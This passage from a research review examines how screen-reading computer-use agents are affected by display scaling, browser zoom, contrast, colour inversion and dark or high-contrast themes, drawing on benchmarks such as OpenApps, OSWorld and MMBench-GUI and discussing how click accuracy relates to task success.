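Li and colleagues explain that a small crop leaves out helpful context and a large one exceeds what the model can process well. The pattern resembles the classifier results, with accuracy highest at a middle size that depends on the network.

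ReGround can't help if the first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. When asked to delete a file, it chose a tab in a code editor open in the background. ScreenSeekeR, the team's more elaborate method, has GPT-4o suggest where the target is likely to be and which controls are probably next to it. OS-Atlas then searches those areas in turn, and GPT-4o checks the answer. GPT-4o had located almost nothing when it had to give coordinates itself, but its general knowledge of how software is laid out helped raise accuracy to 48.1%, about eight points higher than with a plain crop.

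*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained models to narrow their focus in several steps. Its method raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 42.0% to 52.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model without specialised interface training, from 26.8% to 38.7%. Both models had extra training as well as extra views of the screen, so the gains are not due to cropping alone.

ReGround's crop restores pixels, but it also removes most of the wrong answers, and a model choosing among ten buttons will do better than one choosing among two hundred even if both images are equally sharp. A simple control would be to crop the same area and then shrink it until the icons are as small as they were in the full screenshot. Any remaining improvement would come from having fewer distractions. Li and colleagues didn't run this control, so the increase from 18.9% to 40.2% is an upper limit on the gain from restored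 detail.

Anthropic reports that splitting a screenshot into tiles and sending them separately did not improve Claude's click accuracy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the OS-Atlas results. Tiles follow a fixed grid, which can cut a control in half, whereas ReGround centres its crop on a guess at the target's location. The Claude models were also much stronger to begin with.

Claude's zoom action, which enlarges one region of the screen, helps with reading more than with aiming, because the model must still give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. On a 4K display shrunk to 1,456 pixels, an icon that was clear in the enlarged view is only 6 pixels wide in those coordinates, and an error of four pixels misses it. In ReGround, the final answer refers to the crop, so the target is larger for both reading and aiming. For very small controls, Anthropic suggests using keyboard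 shortcuts or enlarging the interface.

### Browser zoom and further training

Wang and colleagues tested models at 70% browser zoom, which redraws the page at a smaller size. The screenshots themselves were hardly shrunk, because the models accept images of up to 12.8 million pixels, more than a 4K screen contains.

The zoom lowered accuracy significantly in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered three models, two kinds of instruction, and answers with and without written reasoning.

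Shrinking only the text did no significant harm, but text size may still matter, because this test shrank the text less than 70% zoom would. The software multiplied each font size by 0.8, with a minimum of 11 pixels, so 16-pixel text became 12.8 pixels and 13-pixel text became 11. At 70% zoom, the same text would be 11.2 and 9.1 pixels, and the buttons would shrink too.

At 70% browser zoom, a button has about half its former area and usually sits somewhere else on the screen. Either change could explain the losses. Wang and colleagues favour the change in position, because they think the models had memorised where things were. Shrinking the original screenshot to 70% would help separate the two explanations, because it reduces the targets by the same amount but keeps their relative positions. If that did as much harm as the browser zoom, target size would be the more likely cause.

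The team then tried to remove the weakness by training UI-TARS further with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, in this case equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. Some of the training pages were at 70% zoom. If training on a condition makes a model tolerate it, zooming out should then have reduced performance less.

| Further training | Accuracy on unaltered pages | Loss at 70% zoom, target named | Loss at 70% zoom, target described by its neighbour |
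|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500 examples with smaller text or 70% zoom | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 25,000 examples from other interface collections | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 25,000 examples, mostly altered pages (three passes) | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |

(The 5.6 points in the first row differ slightly from UI-TARS's 6.2 in the main tests because the team measured it again for this experiment.) Training hardly changed the loss, and the longest training made the model worse on unaltered pages. About 3,100 of the 25,000 training examples, or one in eight, showed a zoomed-out page. Mintun and colleagues' networks needed only a small share of noisy pictures to cope with impulse noise, so this result counts against the view that training data determines what a model tolerates.

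This result doesn't refute that view, because Mintun and colleagues trained whole networks, while a tiny addition to a finished model may be too small to change how the model estimates position and size. Wang and colleagues say that other training methods might succeed. GTA1, which is UI-TARS trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks, offers some support for this. It lost less than UI-TARS when the instruction named the target (3.6 points against 6.2), but more when the instruction described the target by its neighbour (7.9 against 5.4).

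### How well corruption research predicts scaling failures

Corruption research correctly predicts that shrinking an image is harmful. Pixelation was among the worst corruptions for reading text in TextVQA-C, detectors did poorly on corrupted street scenes full of small objects, and models have the same weakness on screenshots. The research does not predict well what happens when a page is redrawn at a different size, because the harm depends on whether the content gets smaller or larger. Zooming out to 70% made models perform worse even though the page stayed sharp, while 200% display scaling can prevent most of the damage from shrinking.

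The evidence on which models hold up best is mixed. Models that were more accurate on ordinary screens usually stayed ahead after the change, as GTA1 did at 70% zoom and UGround did at low resolution, which fits the straight-line pattern from photographs. The exceptions involve resolution itself. SeeClick overtook OS-Atlas on small pictures, and Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.6 more robust to heavy shrinking than Opus 4.6, although Opus is the better reasoner. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their models on corrupted photographs, so it is unknown whether mean corruption error would have predicted these exceptions.

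No one could have predicted the size of the losses from the photograph results. Two models built on the same base lost 17 and 37 points at the same low resolution, and within UGround's results the loss ranged from 2 points on phone text to 28 on web icons. The target's width in the image the model receives is a better starting point, and a developer can calculate it from the display settings before testing. To estimate an error rate from that width, the developer still has to test the particular model on targets of that size.

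## Contrast, colour inversion, dark mode and high-contrast themes

Changing a colour setting usually alters a button's pixel values but not its size or position, whereas changing the display scale alters how many pixels the button occupies. An agent may encounter text that is too faint, a fully inverted screen, a designed dark theme or an operating system's high-contrast mode. Corruption research has tested models on faded and inverted pictures, mostly photographs. The strongest evidence on dark themes comes from a single agent, and there seems to be no published test of a screenshot agent in a high-contrast mode.

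### Two measures of contrast

The contrast corruption in ImageNet-C follows a simple formula. If $p$ is a pixel's value in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is the image's average in that channel, the new value is

$$p' = \mu + c\,(p - \mu)$$

A smaller multiplier $c$ makes the picture fainter. Because $\mu$ depends on the whole picture, the same button ends up a different colour on a mostly white screen than on a mostly grey one.

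The web accessibility standard compares only two colours, such as a label and its background. It first works out each colour's relative luminance, which is 0 for black and 1 for white:

$$L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue light, which differ from the stored pixel values because image files record brightness on a curve. If $L_1$ is the lighter colour's luminance and $L_2$ the darker one's, the contrast ratio is

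$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

Black text on a white background has a contrast ratio of 21:1. The standard's usual minimum for ordinary text is 4.5:1, which the grey #767676 only just meets on a white page.

The ratios below show how severe the ImageNet-C test is for a screenshot. I calculated them by applying its formula to text on a mostly white page with an average pixel value of 0.9.

| Contrast setting | Black text | Grey text (#767676) |
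|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21:1 | 4.5:1 |
| Mildest ($c = 0.4$) | 3.0:1 | 1.7:1 |
| Most severe ($c = 0.05$) | 1.1:1 | 1.1:1 |

Even the mildest setting makes black text fainter than the standard allows. At the most severe setting, though, black text still differs from the page by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, so software could restore it almost perfectly by stretching the brightness range. Fading a picture therefore removes much less information than strong blur.

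The measured losses are correspondingly modest. The most severe setting lowered LLaVA 1.5's score on reading text in photographs by about 6 points, and contrast changes to finished screenshots did little harm to Zhao and colleagues' grounding models. For uniformly faded screens, this evidence suggests that corruption results carry over to screenshot-reading agents, at least in predicting that the damage will be small.

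Real pages tend to have a few faint elements among many clear ones, and neither test reproduces this mix. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a model to make such pages. The model must reduce the contrast of borders, fills and icons below 3:1, the standard's minimum for these elements, while keeping all text readable. Running an agent on the original and altered pages would show how much it relies on outlines to find, say, an empty text box.

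### Inverted colours

The grey #767676 has a value of 118 in all three channels, so inversion turns it into #898989 ($255 - 118 = 137$ in each channel) and turns the white page black. The luminance of the text rises from 0.181 to 0.250, and the contrast ratio rises from about 4.5:1 ($1.05/0.231$) to 6:1 ($0.300/0.05$). The text stands out more, although the screen as a whole looks less like most screens in a model's training data.

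Other colours behave differently. Ullrich and colleagues print a sample settings file for the OpenApps calendar application, which has a white background. The table shows how exact inversion would change four of its colours.

| Element | Original colour | Contrast with white | Inverted colour | Contrast with black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Near-black (#212529) | 15.4:1 | Pale grey (#dedad6) | 15.1:1 |
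| Buttons and links | Blue (#1095c1) | 3.4:1 | Orange (#ef6a3e) | 6.8:1 |
| Error messages | Red (#dc3545) | 4.5:1 | Turquoise (#23caba) | 10.2:1 |
| Borders | Pale grey (#ced4da) | 1.5:1 | Dark brown (#312b25) | 1.5:1 |

After inversion, nothing is noticeably harder to see, and the coloured elements are much easier to see. But the blue button is now orange, so an agent told to click the blue button would not find one, and an error message no longer has the colour that usually signals an error.

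In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), Hosseini and colleagues showed that image classifiers that did well on ordinary pictures were much less accurate on colour-inverted ones. Inversion keeps the outline of every object, so they concluded that networks trained only on raw images are poor at recognising what makes an object what it is.

One remedy is to add negative images to the training data. *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images* (2021) reports that this didn't necessarily produce perfect accuracy on handwritten digits. However, perfect accuracy is a demanding standard, and the paper doesn't establish whether negative images help a network generalize.

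Newer models still perform worse on colour-inverted images. Saxena and colleagues measured a 10-point loss. Inversion removes no detail, so the loss fits the view that training data determines which image changes a model can handle. A direct test would compare models trained on different numbers of inverted images.

### Recoloured pictures

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models on a gentler change. They took pictures from an existing benchmark and shifted their hues by 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the colour wheel. They applied each shift to the whole picture, the object the question was about or the largest unrelated area. Reviewers removed edits that looked unnatural or were barely visible, which left 493 original pictures. The answers to the questions didn't depend on colour.

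A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and on every recoloured version. Scores ranged from 38.7% for a very small model, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B. Under this strict rule, a model that was right 95% of the time on each of the ten versions, with independent errors, would get credit for only about 60% of pictures ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). A low score can therefore reflect occasional errors or a poor understanding of the original picture, as well as sensitivity to colour.

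On the same pictures, GPT-4o scored 46.2% when it answered directly and 69.9% when it reasoned in words first. Gemini 2 Flash rose only from 70.7% to 73.6%. Liang and colleagues had expected performance under colour changes to depend mainly on the vision encoder. They suggest that reasoning made the models more confident in correct answers. Whatever the reason, many of GPT-4o's failures can't have come from the encoder losing the necessary information.

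Six of the models in ColorBench also have scores on R-Bench, the test of distorted pictures, so we can compare their tolerance of corruption with their tolerance of new colours.

| Model | R-Bench (distorted pictures) | ColorBench robustness (recoloured pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.1 | 69.8 |
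| InternVL2-76B | 74.1 | 68.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 77.2 | 86.2 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order except for one pair, so scores on distorted pictures would have been a good guide for choosing among these models for recoloured ones. However, neither score is adjusted for accuracy on unaltered pictures, so both may simply reflect which models are better overall. The comparison supports using corruption tests to rank models of one family, but doesn't show that tolerating blur and tolerating new colours are the same ability.

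ColorBench is also weak evidence about dark mode. Its edits rotate hue, which leaves black, white and grey unchanged because they have no hue. On a typical light screenshot, the blue buttons would change colour while the black text and white background stayed the same. The edits are therefore closer to a change of brand colours than to a switch to a dark theme.

### How designers build a dark theme

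Designers of dark themes leave photographs unchanged, because people would look strange in negative. They usually keep brand colours, perhaps slightly adjusted, because these identify the product, and they keep warnings red because users recognise red as a warning.

On a white page, a soft shadow makes a menu appear to float above the page. A near-black page has almost no room for anything darker, and exact inversion would turn the shadow into a pale glow, so in dark mode designers commonly make the menu a slightly lighter grey than the page behind it.

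A dark theme can increase contrast. The blue in the OpenApps settings file has a ratio of 3.4:1 on white but 5.4:1 on #121212, a dark grey that designers often use as a background. Contrast is more likely to fail where a designer has forgotten to change a colour. If the near-black main text kept its colour on the same dark grey, its ratio would fall from 15.4:1 to 1.2:1, and the words would be almost invisible while everything around them stayed clear.

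Some colour changes never reach the agent. Many systems add a warm night-time tint after the point where software captures the screen, so the user sees an orange display while the screenshot keeps its ordinary colours.

### Agents in eight versions of OpenApps

The six applications in OpenApps are a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Researchers can change the theme in the settings files without changing anything else.

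Ullrich and colleagues tested seven agents on eight versions of the same six applications. One version was the default. Three changed the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or an ornate script font. The other four changed the content, with long descriptions, misleading descriptions, text meant to derail the agent, or a German translation. Each change applied to all six applications at once. The agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in a total of more than 10,000 runs. The agents included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the results describe models from 2025 and earlier.

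*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which assesses several agent benchmarks, credits OpenApps with varying appearance and content independently. The paper also notes that OpenApps uses synthetic applications and has no separate step to check that its tasks work as intended.

In the best-known result, the success rate of one agent, Kimi-VL, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another, excluding tasks it never completed in any version. Switching to German or adding the derailing text lowered its success rate more than the dark theme did. Over all 15 tasks, Kimi-VL averaged 21% in the default version, 12% in the dark theme, 2% in German and 2% with the derailing text.

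The next table isolates appearance. It gives average success over all tasks for the six agents with published results.

| Agent | Default | Dark | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

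Five of the six agents did worse in the dark theme than in the default, but most of the drops were only a few points and could be chance, since each agent attempted each task only a few times. UI-TARS is the clear exception. Its average over all 15 tasks fell sharply, so the problem wasn't limited to the map page, where it failed to remove a saved place.

In the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an application unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default theme. It also got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. Ullrich and colleagues classify opening an unrelated application as a misunderstanding of the user's intent. But the instructions were the same in both themes, so it seems more likely that UI-TARS misread the screen and chose the wrong application.

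### The collapse at one screen size

Ullrich and colleagues also ran UI-TARS at three screen sizes, and the dark theme turned out to be harmful at only one of them.

| Screen size | Default | Dark | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1280×720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| 480×320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

(The default score at 1920×1080 is higher here than in the previous table, probably because this one leaves out tasks that UI-TARS never completed.)

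The dark theme lowered UI-TARS's score by two points at 1280×720 and by one point at 480×320. The theme's colours, and therefore its contrast ratios, don't depend on screen size. If faint contrast or unfamiliar colours were enough to make the agent fail, it should have failed at 1280×720 too.

The cause must involve both the theme and the screen size. The software may have shrunk the largest screenshots before UI-TARS received them. Shrinking blends thin strokes into their background, so faint strokes might disappear while the default theme's black text stayed readable. Alternatively, the dark screenshots UI-TARS learned from may have been mostly small. A technical fault in one set of runs is also possible, although a separate experiment with fewer tasks found a similar drop, from 67% in the default theme to 0% in the dark one.

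The other agents' results don't settle the question. In that separate experiment, GPT-4o completed every task in both themes when it had the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, but with the tree it didn't need to read the dark screen. With screenshots alone, it completed only 11% of tasks in either theme, which left little room for a drop. UI-TARS was the only agent limited to screenshots that did well enough in the default theme for a large drop to be visible.

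In another small test, UI-TARS added items to a to-do list in every run with each of three colour palettes popular among web designers, but in only 33% of runs with Roboto, a very common font. The test had just three tasks, so one or two failures could change the result a great deal.

Only the theme changed, so it is fair to attribute this agent's collapse at this screen size to the dark theme, but the results don't show which part of the theme was responsible. Ullrich and colleagues suggest lower contrast but don't report their themes' contrast ratios. Researchers could easily use the settings file to narrow down the cause. They could brighten the dark theme's text without changing the background, or return one element at a time to its default colour, and see when the agent recovers.

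For now, the evidence on dark themes favours the view that interface changes are a different problem from image corruption. A single score for tolerance of low contrast could not have predicted that an agent would work in a dark theme on one screen and fail in the same theme on a larger one. But if shrinking the larger screenshot turns out to be the cause, corruption research that tested low contrast and lost detail together could have partly predicted the failure.

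### Other comparisons of light and dark screens

No other agent study has reported a collapse like UI-TARS's, but none has isolated the effect of the theme as carefully. Gong and colleagues found in a rough comparison that only two of nine phone agents did worse in a dark theme. Wang and colleagues changed more than colour when they restyled their pages.

Wu and colleagues tested newer models, using GPT-5.5 for six of their seven agents and Claude Opus 4.8 for the other. Three of their disturbances alter colour or contrast. One inverts a page's colours and dims it, as if the user had accidentally switched on an inverted display. Another gives web text a low-contrast colour, and the third lays a semi-transparent dark layer over a phone application. The dark layer is closer to faded contrast than to a dark theme, since a black layer at 50% opacity would lower the contrast of #767676 text on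 white from 4.5:1 to 2.8:1.

Wu and colleagues don't give separate scores for these three disturbances. Visual disturbances as a group lowered task completion by 16.0% relative to undisturbed runs, less than problems with timing (35.3%) or misleading content (26.7%). For two agents that saw only screenshots, Claude Computer Use and Self-Operating Computer, the drops were 6.6% and 10.1%. But the group also includes cookie banners, pop-ups and embedded pages, so we can't tell from these figures how much the three disturbances contributed.

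One disturbance, which blurs the page and removes its colour, had almost no effect on task completion. However, the study divided 172 web tasks among more than 30 disturbances, so each result is based on only about five tasks. The study gives some evidence that newer agents cope with altered colours, but a proper comparison would need far more tasks in each theme.

A fair comparison would also have to keep the user's content the same. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, gave six phone agents the same tasks on apps filled with different users' content. The agents' step completion rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens that varied with the user than on screens that were the same for everyone. If researchers compared one person's phone in dark mode with another person's in light mode, they could easily mistake an effect of content for an effect of colour.

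### High-contrast modes

Besides increasing contrast, high-contrast mode in Windows replaces an application's own palette with a few system colours for backgrounds, text, links, buttons and selected items. It may also add borders and remove decorative backgrounds. Text and outlines become easier to see, but meaning the application conveyed through its own colours can be lost. For example, if an application marks the open tab only with a pale blue background, all its tabs may look the same once the system replaces that colour.

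Research on people suggests this risk is real. *Investigating Color Blind User Interface Accessibility via Simulated Interfaces* (2024) compared screenshots of applications as they would appear to people with colour blindness. Screenshots taken in Windows high-contrast mode scored significantly lower than the others for both function and appearance. The lower function score surprised the researchers, who suspected that many applications adapt poorly to it and lose important visual information. Only the messaging program Slack looked noticeably better, and it used its own theme for colour-blind users instead of the Windows one.

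That study didn't test agents, and colour blindness may have made some of the problems worse. The closest result for agents comes from the black-and-white theme in OpenApps, where five of the six agents did slightly better than in the default theme. But UI-TARS did worse at all three screen sizes, by 5 to 11 points. The theme was also part of the applications' own design, whereas a Windows mode imposes its colours on programs that may not be designed for them.

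The ImageNet-C contrast test only lowers contrast, so it can't be used to predict how agents will perform in high-contrast mode. If only legibility matters, agents should do at least as well in that mode as in the default one. If they depend on familiar colours, or on colours that carry meaning, they should do worse. No direct measurement supports either prediction. Browser-testing tools can already force a page into a limited system palette, so researchers could run existing web tasks in both modes without building a new benchmark. People would have to attempt the same tasks to check that high-contrast mode hadn't removed necessary information.

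## From a misread screen to a failed task

Most of the evidence on scaling and colour comes from single clicks or from questions about pictures, but users care whether an agent finishes the job. A small loss in perception can ruin a long task if every click has to be right, but it may do no harm if the agent detects its mistakes and tries again.

### Step errors and recovery

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of earlier steps, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. If $p = 0.95$, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time.

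Now suppose the agent notices a share $r$ of its misses and retries the step, as often as it needs to. The step's eventual chance of success, $q$, is the chance of getting it right at once plus the chance of a noticed miss followed by a fresh start, so $q = p + (1-p)\,r\,q$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p}{1 - r(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, $q$ is about 0.99 and the 20-step task succeeds 81% of the time.

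| Accuracy of each attempt | 20-step task, no recovery | 20-step task, 80% of misses noticed and retried |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 81% |
| 90% | 12% | 64% |
| 85% | 4% | 50% |

Both columns are calculated as if misses were independent, but after a theme change they are not. If a model can't make out a grey icon on a dark background, it will probably miss the icon on the second and third attempts too.

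For example, suppose 5% of an application's controls are unreadable in the dark theme and the model always clicks the rest correctly. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but retrying no longer helps. A task that needs 20 different controls, picked at random, succeeds 36% of the time with or without retries. A task that uses one randomly picked control 20 times succeeds 95% of the time, because it fails only if that control is unreadable. Task success rates can therefore differ widely at the same average accuracy, so a grounding test that reports only the average isn't enough to predict them.

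Misses can also have consequences that the formula leaves out. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. More than 75% of a sample of 550 failures involved inaccurate clicks, though the clicks didn't necessarily cause the failures. Some agents kept clicking and missing until they ran out of steps. Others opened a pop-up or an unrelated program by accident and couldn't get back. These cases show why an agent can't always undo a mistake, even if it notices it.

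### Early tests on desktops and phones

Xie and colleagues also tested how agents coped with a rearranged desktop. They chose 28 tasks on which agents did relatively well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. At the start of each task, they moved the application window, shrank it to its minimum size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. The success rate fell by a relative 60% to 80%, which would leave agents completing roughly 10% to 20% of the tasks. Agents could sometimes switch to the right window but failed to maximise it.

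This large drop is weak evidence about the effect of misread pixels. The agent, GPT-4V, used Set-of-Mark, which draws a numbered box around each element with the help of the accessibility tree. The agent could choose an element by its number, so it never had to work out where to click. The way the team chose the tasks may also exaggerate the drop. If the 50.79% comes from the same runs used to select the tasks, some of those successes were probably lucky, and the score would have fallen somewhat on a second run even with nothing disturbed.

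Another OSWorld test is closer to image corruption. Xie and colleagues gave the agent shrunken screenshots on a tenth of the tasks. The harm from low resolution depended on how the agent had to answer. Smaller screenshots lowered its success rate when it had to give coordinates, but shrinking them to 768×432 helped slightly when it could choose a numbered box. Part of the loss may not be visual, however, because the agent had to give coordinates for the full-size screen while looking at a smaller one.

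Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) set up 131 everyday Android tasks in *B-MoCA*, such as creating an alarm, on devices with different icon positions and sizes, wallpapers, languages and screen formats. They also varied icon position, display density and language separately for an agent based on GPT-4o. Moving the icons did the most harm, because the agent had to search for the application it needed. When Wikipedia was missing from the home screen, the agent tapped the Walmart icon. Enlarging everything on the screen did more harm than shrinking it, and switching to French had little effect.

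That agent received only a text description of the screen, so none of its errors came from misreading pixels. The separate tests also left out wallpaper and dark mode. Other agents in *B-MoCA* do look at the screen. Lee and colleagues trained them on human demonstrations from 35 device configurations. These agents could succeed more than 90% of the time on the configurations they had trained on, but averaged less than 60% on new ones and struggled when a new configuration changed the screen severely.

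More varied training helped. On a task of finding a page in the language settings, success rose from 23% for an agent trained on 7 configurations to 53% for one trained on 35. This fits the view that training data determines what a model tolerates, although the second agent probably also saw more demonstrations.

### Newer agents on altered screens

Changing the screen resolution lowered the success rate of all nine models that Sun and colleagues tested on OSWorld tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate fell from 24.2% to 11.7%, but only to 23.3% when screensaver-like marks were scattered over the screen. Low resolution was also the most harmful change in Zhao and colleagues' single-click tests.

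Accumulated missed clicks could also plausibly explain the size of the drop. In the browser-zoom tests by Wang and colleagues, UI-TARS hit 91.0% of named targets at normal zoom and 84.9% at 70% zoom. At those rates, a task requiring ten such clicks in a row would succeed 39% of the time at normal zoom and 19% at 70% zoom, so a loss of six points per click would halve task success. But browser zoom and screen resolution are different changes, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

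Sun and colleagues tried to make UI-TARS more robust by training it with reinforcement learning on disturbed screens and adding a second agent to watch for unexpected events. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, but success with changed resolution rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%, less than the gain on undisturbed screens. Better monitoring can help an agent notice a pop-up, but it doesn't help much if the agent still clicks in the wrong place.

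The nine phone agents that Gong and colleagues tested completed an average of 19.4% of tasks in both the ordinary and the dark theme, and 11.1% in tablet format. They worked from screenshots alone, so they couldn't have relied on the accessibility tree. Together with UI-TARS's collapse in one version of OpenApps, this suggests that dark themes harm particular agents in particular conditions but are harmless for many others.

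An agent can also lose part of its perception without failing any tasks. The agent in *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) replays recorded workflows and first looks for each button by matching a stored picture of it. When the researchers turned on system-wide dark mode, successful matches fell from 74.4% of lookups to zero, because the stored pictures showed the light theme. Two fallback methods took over, and all nine runs still finished, though someone who had tested only the picture matcher would have expected them to fail. Nine successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%, even if the runs were independent.

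Conversely, an agent can complete a task despite misreading the screen. It might pick the right product without noticing its "sold out" badge, perhaps by luck. *EVIDENT* (2026) scores agents both on completing the task and on finding the evidence their choice should rest on. The two scores were close when the agent only had to match the user's words to visible labels, but much further apart when the task depended on unstated requirements or on visual cues such as icons, badges and colours.

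Wu and colleagues also found that disturbances changed the agents' sequence of actions, which completion rates don't measure. They counted the actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a disturbed run into an undisturbed run of the same task, then divided by the length of the undisturbed run. Visual disturbances lowered completion less than the other three groups did, but they changed the sequence of actions most, with a score of 1.15. Even when both runs succeeded, the average score across all disturbances was 0.81. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since two undisturbed runs would not match exactly either.

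Their measure of completion is also lenient, because it counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds. If the success rate of a single attempt fell from 70% to 50%, and attempts were independent, this measure would fall only from 97% to 88%. A user who runs the agent once per task would see the full 20-point drop.

### Grounding accuracy and task success

If better grounding reliably produces more finished tasks, a simple test of single clicks could replace a more demanding test of whole tasks. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for several models. The table gives average grounding accuracy and the share of single-application tasks completed within 50 steps. In the last two rows, GPT-4o plans the actions and a specialised model finds the targets, so the grounding score is the specialised model's.

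| System | Grounding accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 74.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B | 65.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 26.6% |

Across the five models that worked alone, grounding accuracy and task success have a correlation of 0.97. Ten more points of grounding accuracy go with roughly two more points of task success. But five models is a small sample, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between two models that could hardly locate anything and the other three.

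Swapping parts between models gives better evidence of cause. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B helped GPT-4o find targets, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 9.4% to 26.6%. When GPT-4o took over the planning and UI-TARS still found the targets, the success rate was only 3.6 points higher than UI-TARS achieved alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that grounding (finding the targets) was the main bottleneck.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every agent. In Gong and colleagues' main test of 149 phone tasks, UI-Venus-72B completed 15.4% alone and 36.9% when Gemini 3 Pro planned and UI-Venus still located the targets. In *Surfer 2* (2025), a stronger desktop agent completed 60.1%, 58.4% or 56.9% of OSWorld tasks, depending on which of three models located its targets. The highest and lowest results differ by about a dozen tasks. Once an agent locates targets well enough, locating them better may add few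 completed tasks.

However, an agent can fail even when it knows the right procedure. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks. The agent worked faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. It still had to find each control, keep track of what had changed and carry out a long sequence without a serious mistake.

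None of these comparisons measures how one agent's task success changes when its screen changes, and the available estimates disagree. Based on the trend across the five models, UI-TARS's six-point loss at 70% zoom should lower task success by one to two points. By the ten-click arithmetic, the drop should be about 20 points. The first estimate comes from comparing different models, which also differ in planning, while the second assumes that an agent never recovers from a missed click. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to run the same agent on single clicks and on whole tasks, in both versions of the interface.

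### Pixels and the accessibility tree

Giving an agent the accessibility tree as well as screenshots may protect against a misread screen, but it doesn't help every model. In OSWorld, adding the tree raised GPT-4V's task completion rate from 5.3% to 12.2% but lowered Gemini Pro Vision's from 5.8% to 3.5%. *ComponentBench* (2026) compared a pixel-only mode with Browser-Use, which also gives the model tools for controlling the browser. All four models tested in both modes did better with Browser-Use, passing between 85% and 95% of tasks.

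Structured access helps on ordinary screens too, so these gains don't measure protection against a new theme. *Tactile* (2026) points out that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled, selected or ready for typing.

The benefit is less consistent when the interface changes. Under Wu and colleagues' visual disturbances, agents that clicked on coordinates lost relatively little performance, while several that selected elements from a structured list, including Browser-Use, lost more. However, the web disturbances altered the page's underlying code, so they may have changed the list as well as the picture, and the agents also differed in many other ways. Lee and colleagues' text-reading agent struggled with rearranged icons, so a text description doesn't always protect an agent against layout changes.

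A colour theme is a better case for the tree, because names and roles normally stay the same. To measure the protection, researchers could run one model with and without the tree, in both themes, and compare the two losses:

$$D = (S_{\text{light}}^{\text{pixels}} - S_{\text{dark}}^{\text{pixels}}) - (S_{\text{light}}^{\text{tree}} - S_{\text{dark}}^{\text{tree}})$$

Here $S$ is the task success rate. If an agent fell from 60% to 45% with pixels alone and from 80% to 78% with the tree, $D$ would be 13 points. GPT-4o's results in OpenApps showed that the comparison works only if the light-theme scores are high enough to drop.

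### Separating appearance from run-to-run variation

Agents can give different results even when the screen hasn't changed. In *ComponentBench*, two runs of GPT-5.4 mini under identical conditions had nearly the same overall score, but only 91% of individual results agreed, so about 25 of the 278 tasks switched between success and failure. The problem also affects coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

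When Wang and colleagues restyled a page, the results of some clicks changed. Unless the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, some of those results would have changed even if the page had stayed the same. A study of a new theme therefore needs a control in which the agent repeats the tasks in the old theme.

The main remedy is to pair the tasks. The agent attempts each task in both themes, with the same user content and the same instruction, and researchers compare the results task by task. A hard task is then hard on both sides of the comparison, so its difficulty cancels out. With $M$ tasks and $n$ runs of each task in each theme, the variance of the average difference is approximately

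$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v_{\text{light}} + v_{\text{dark}}}{n}\right)$$

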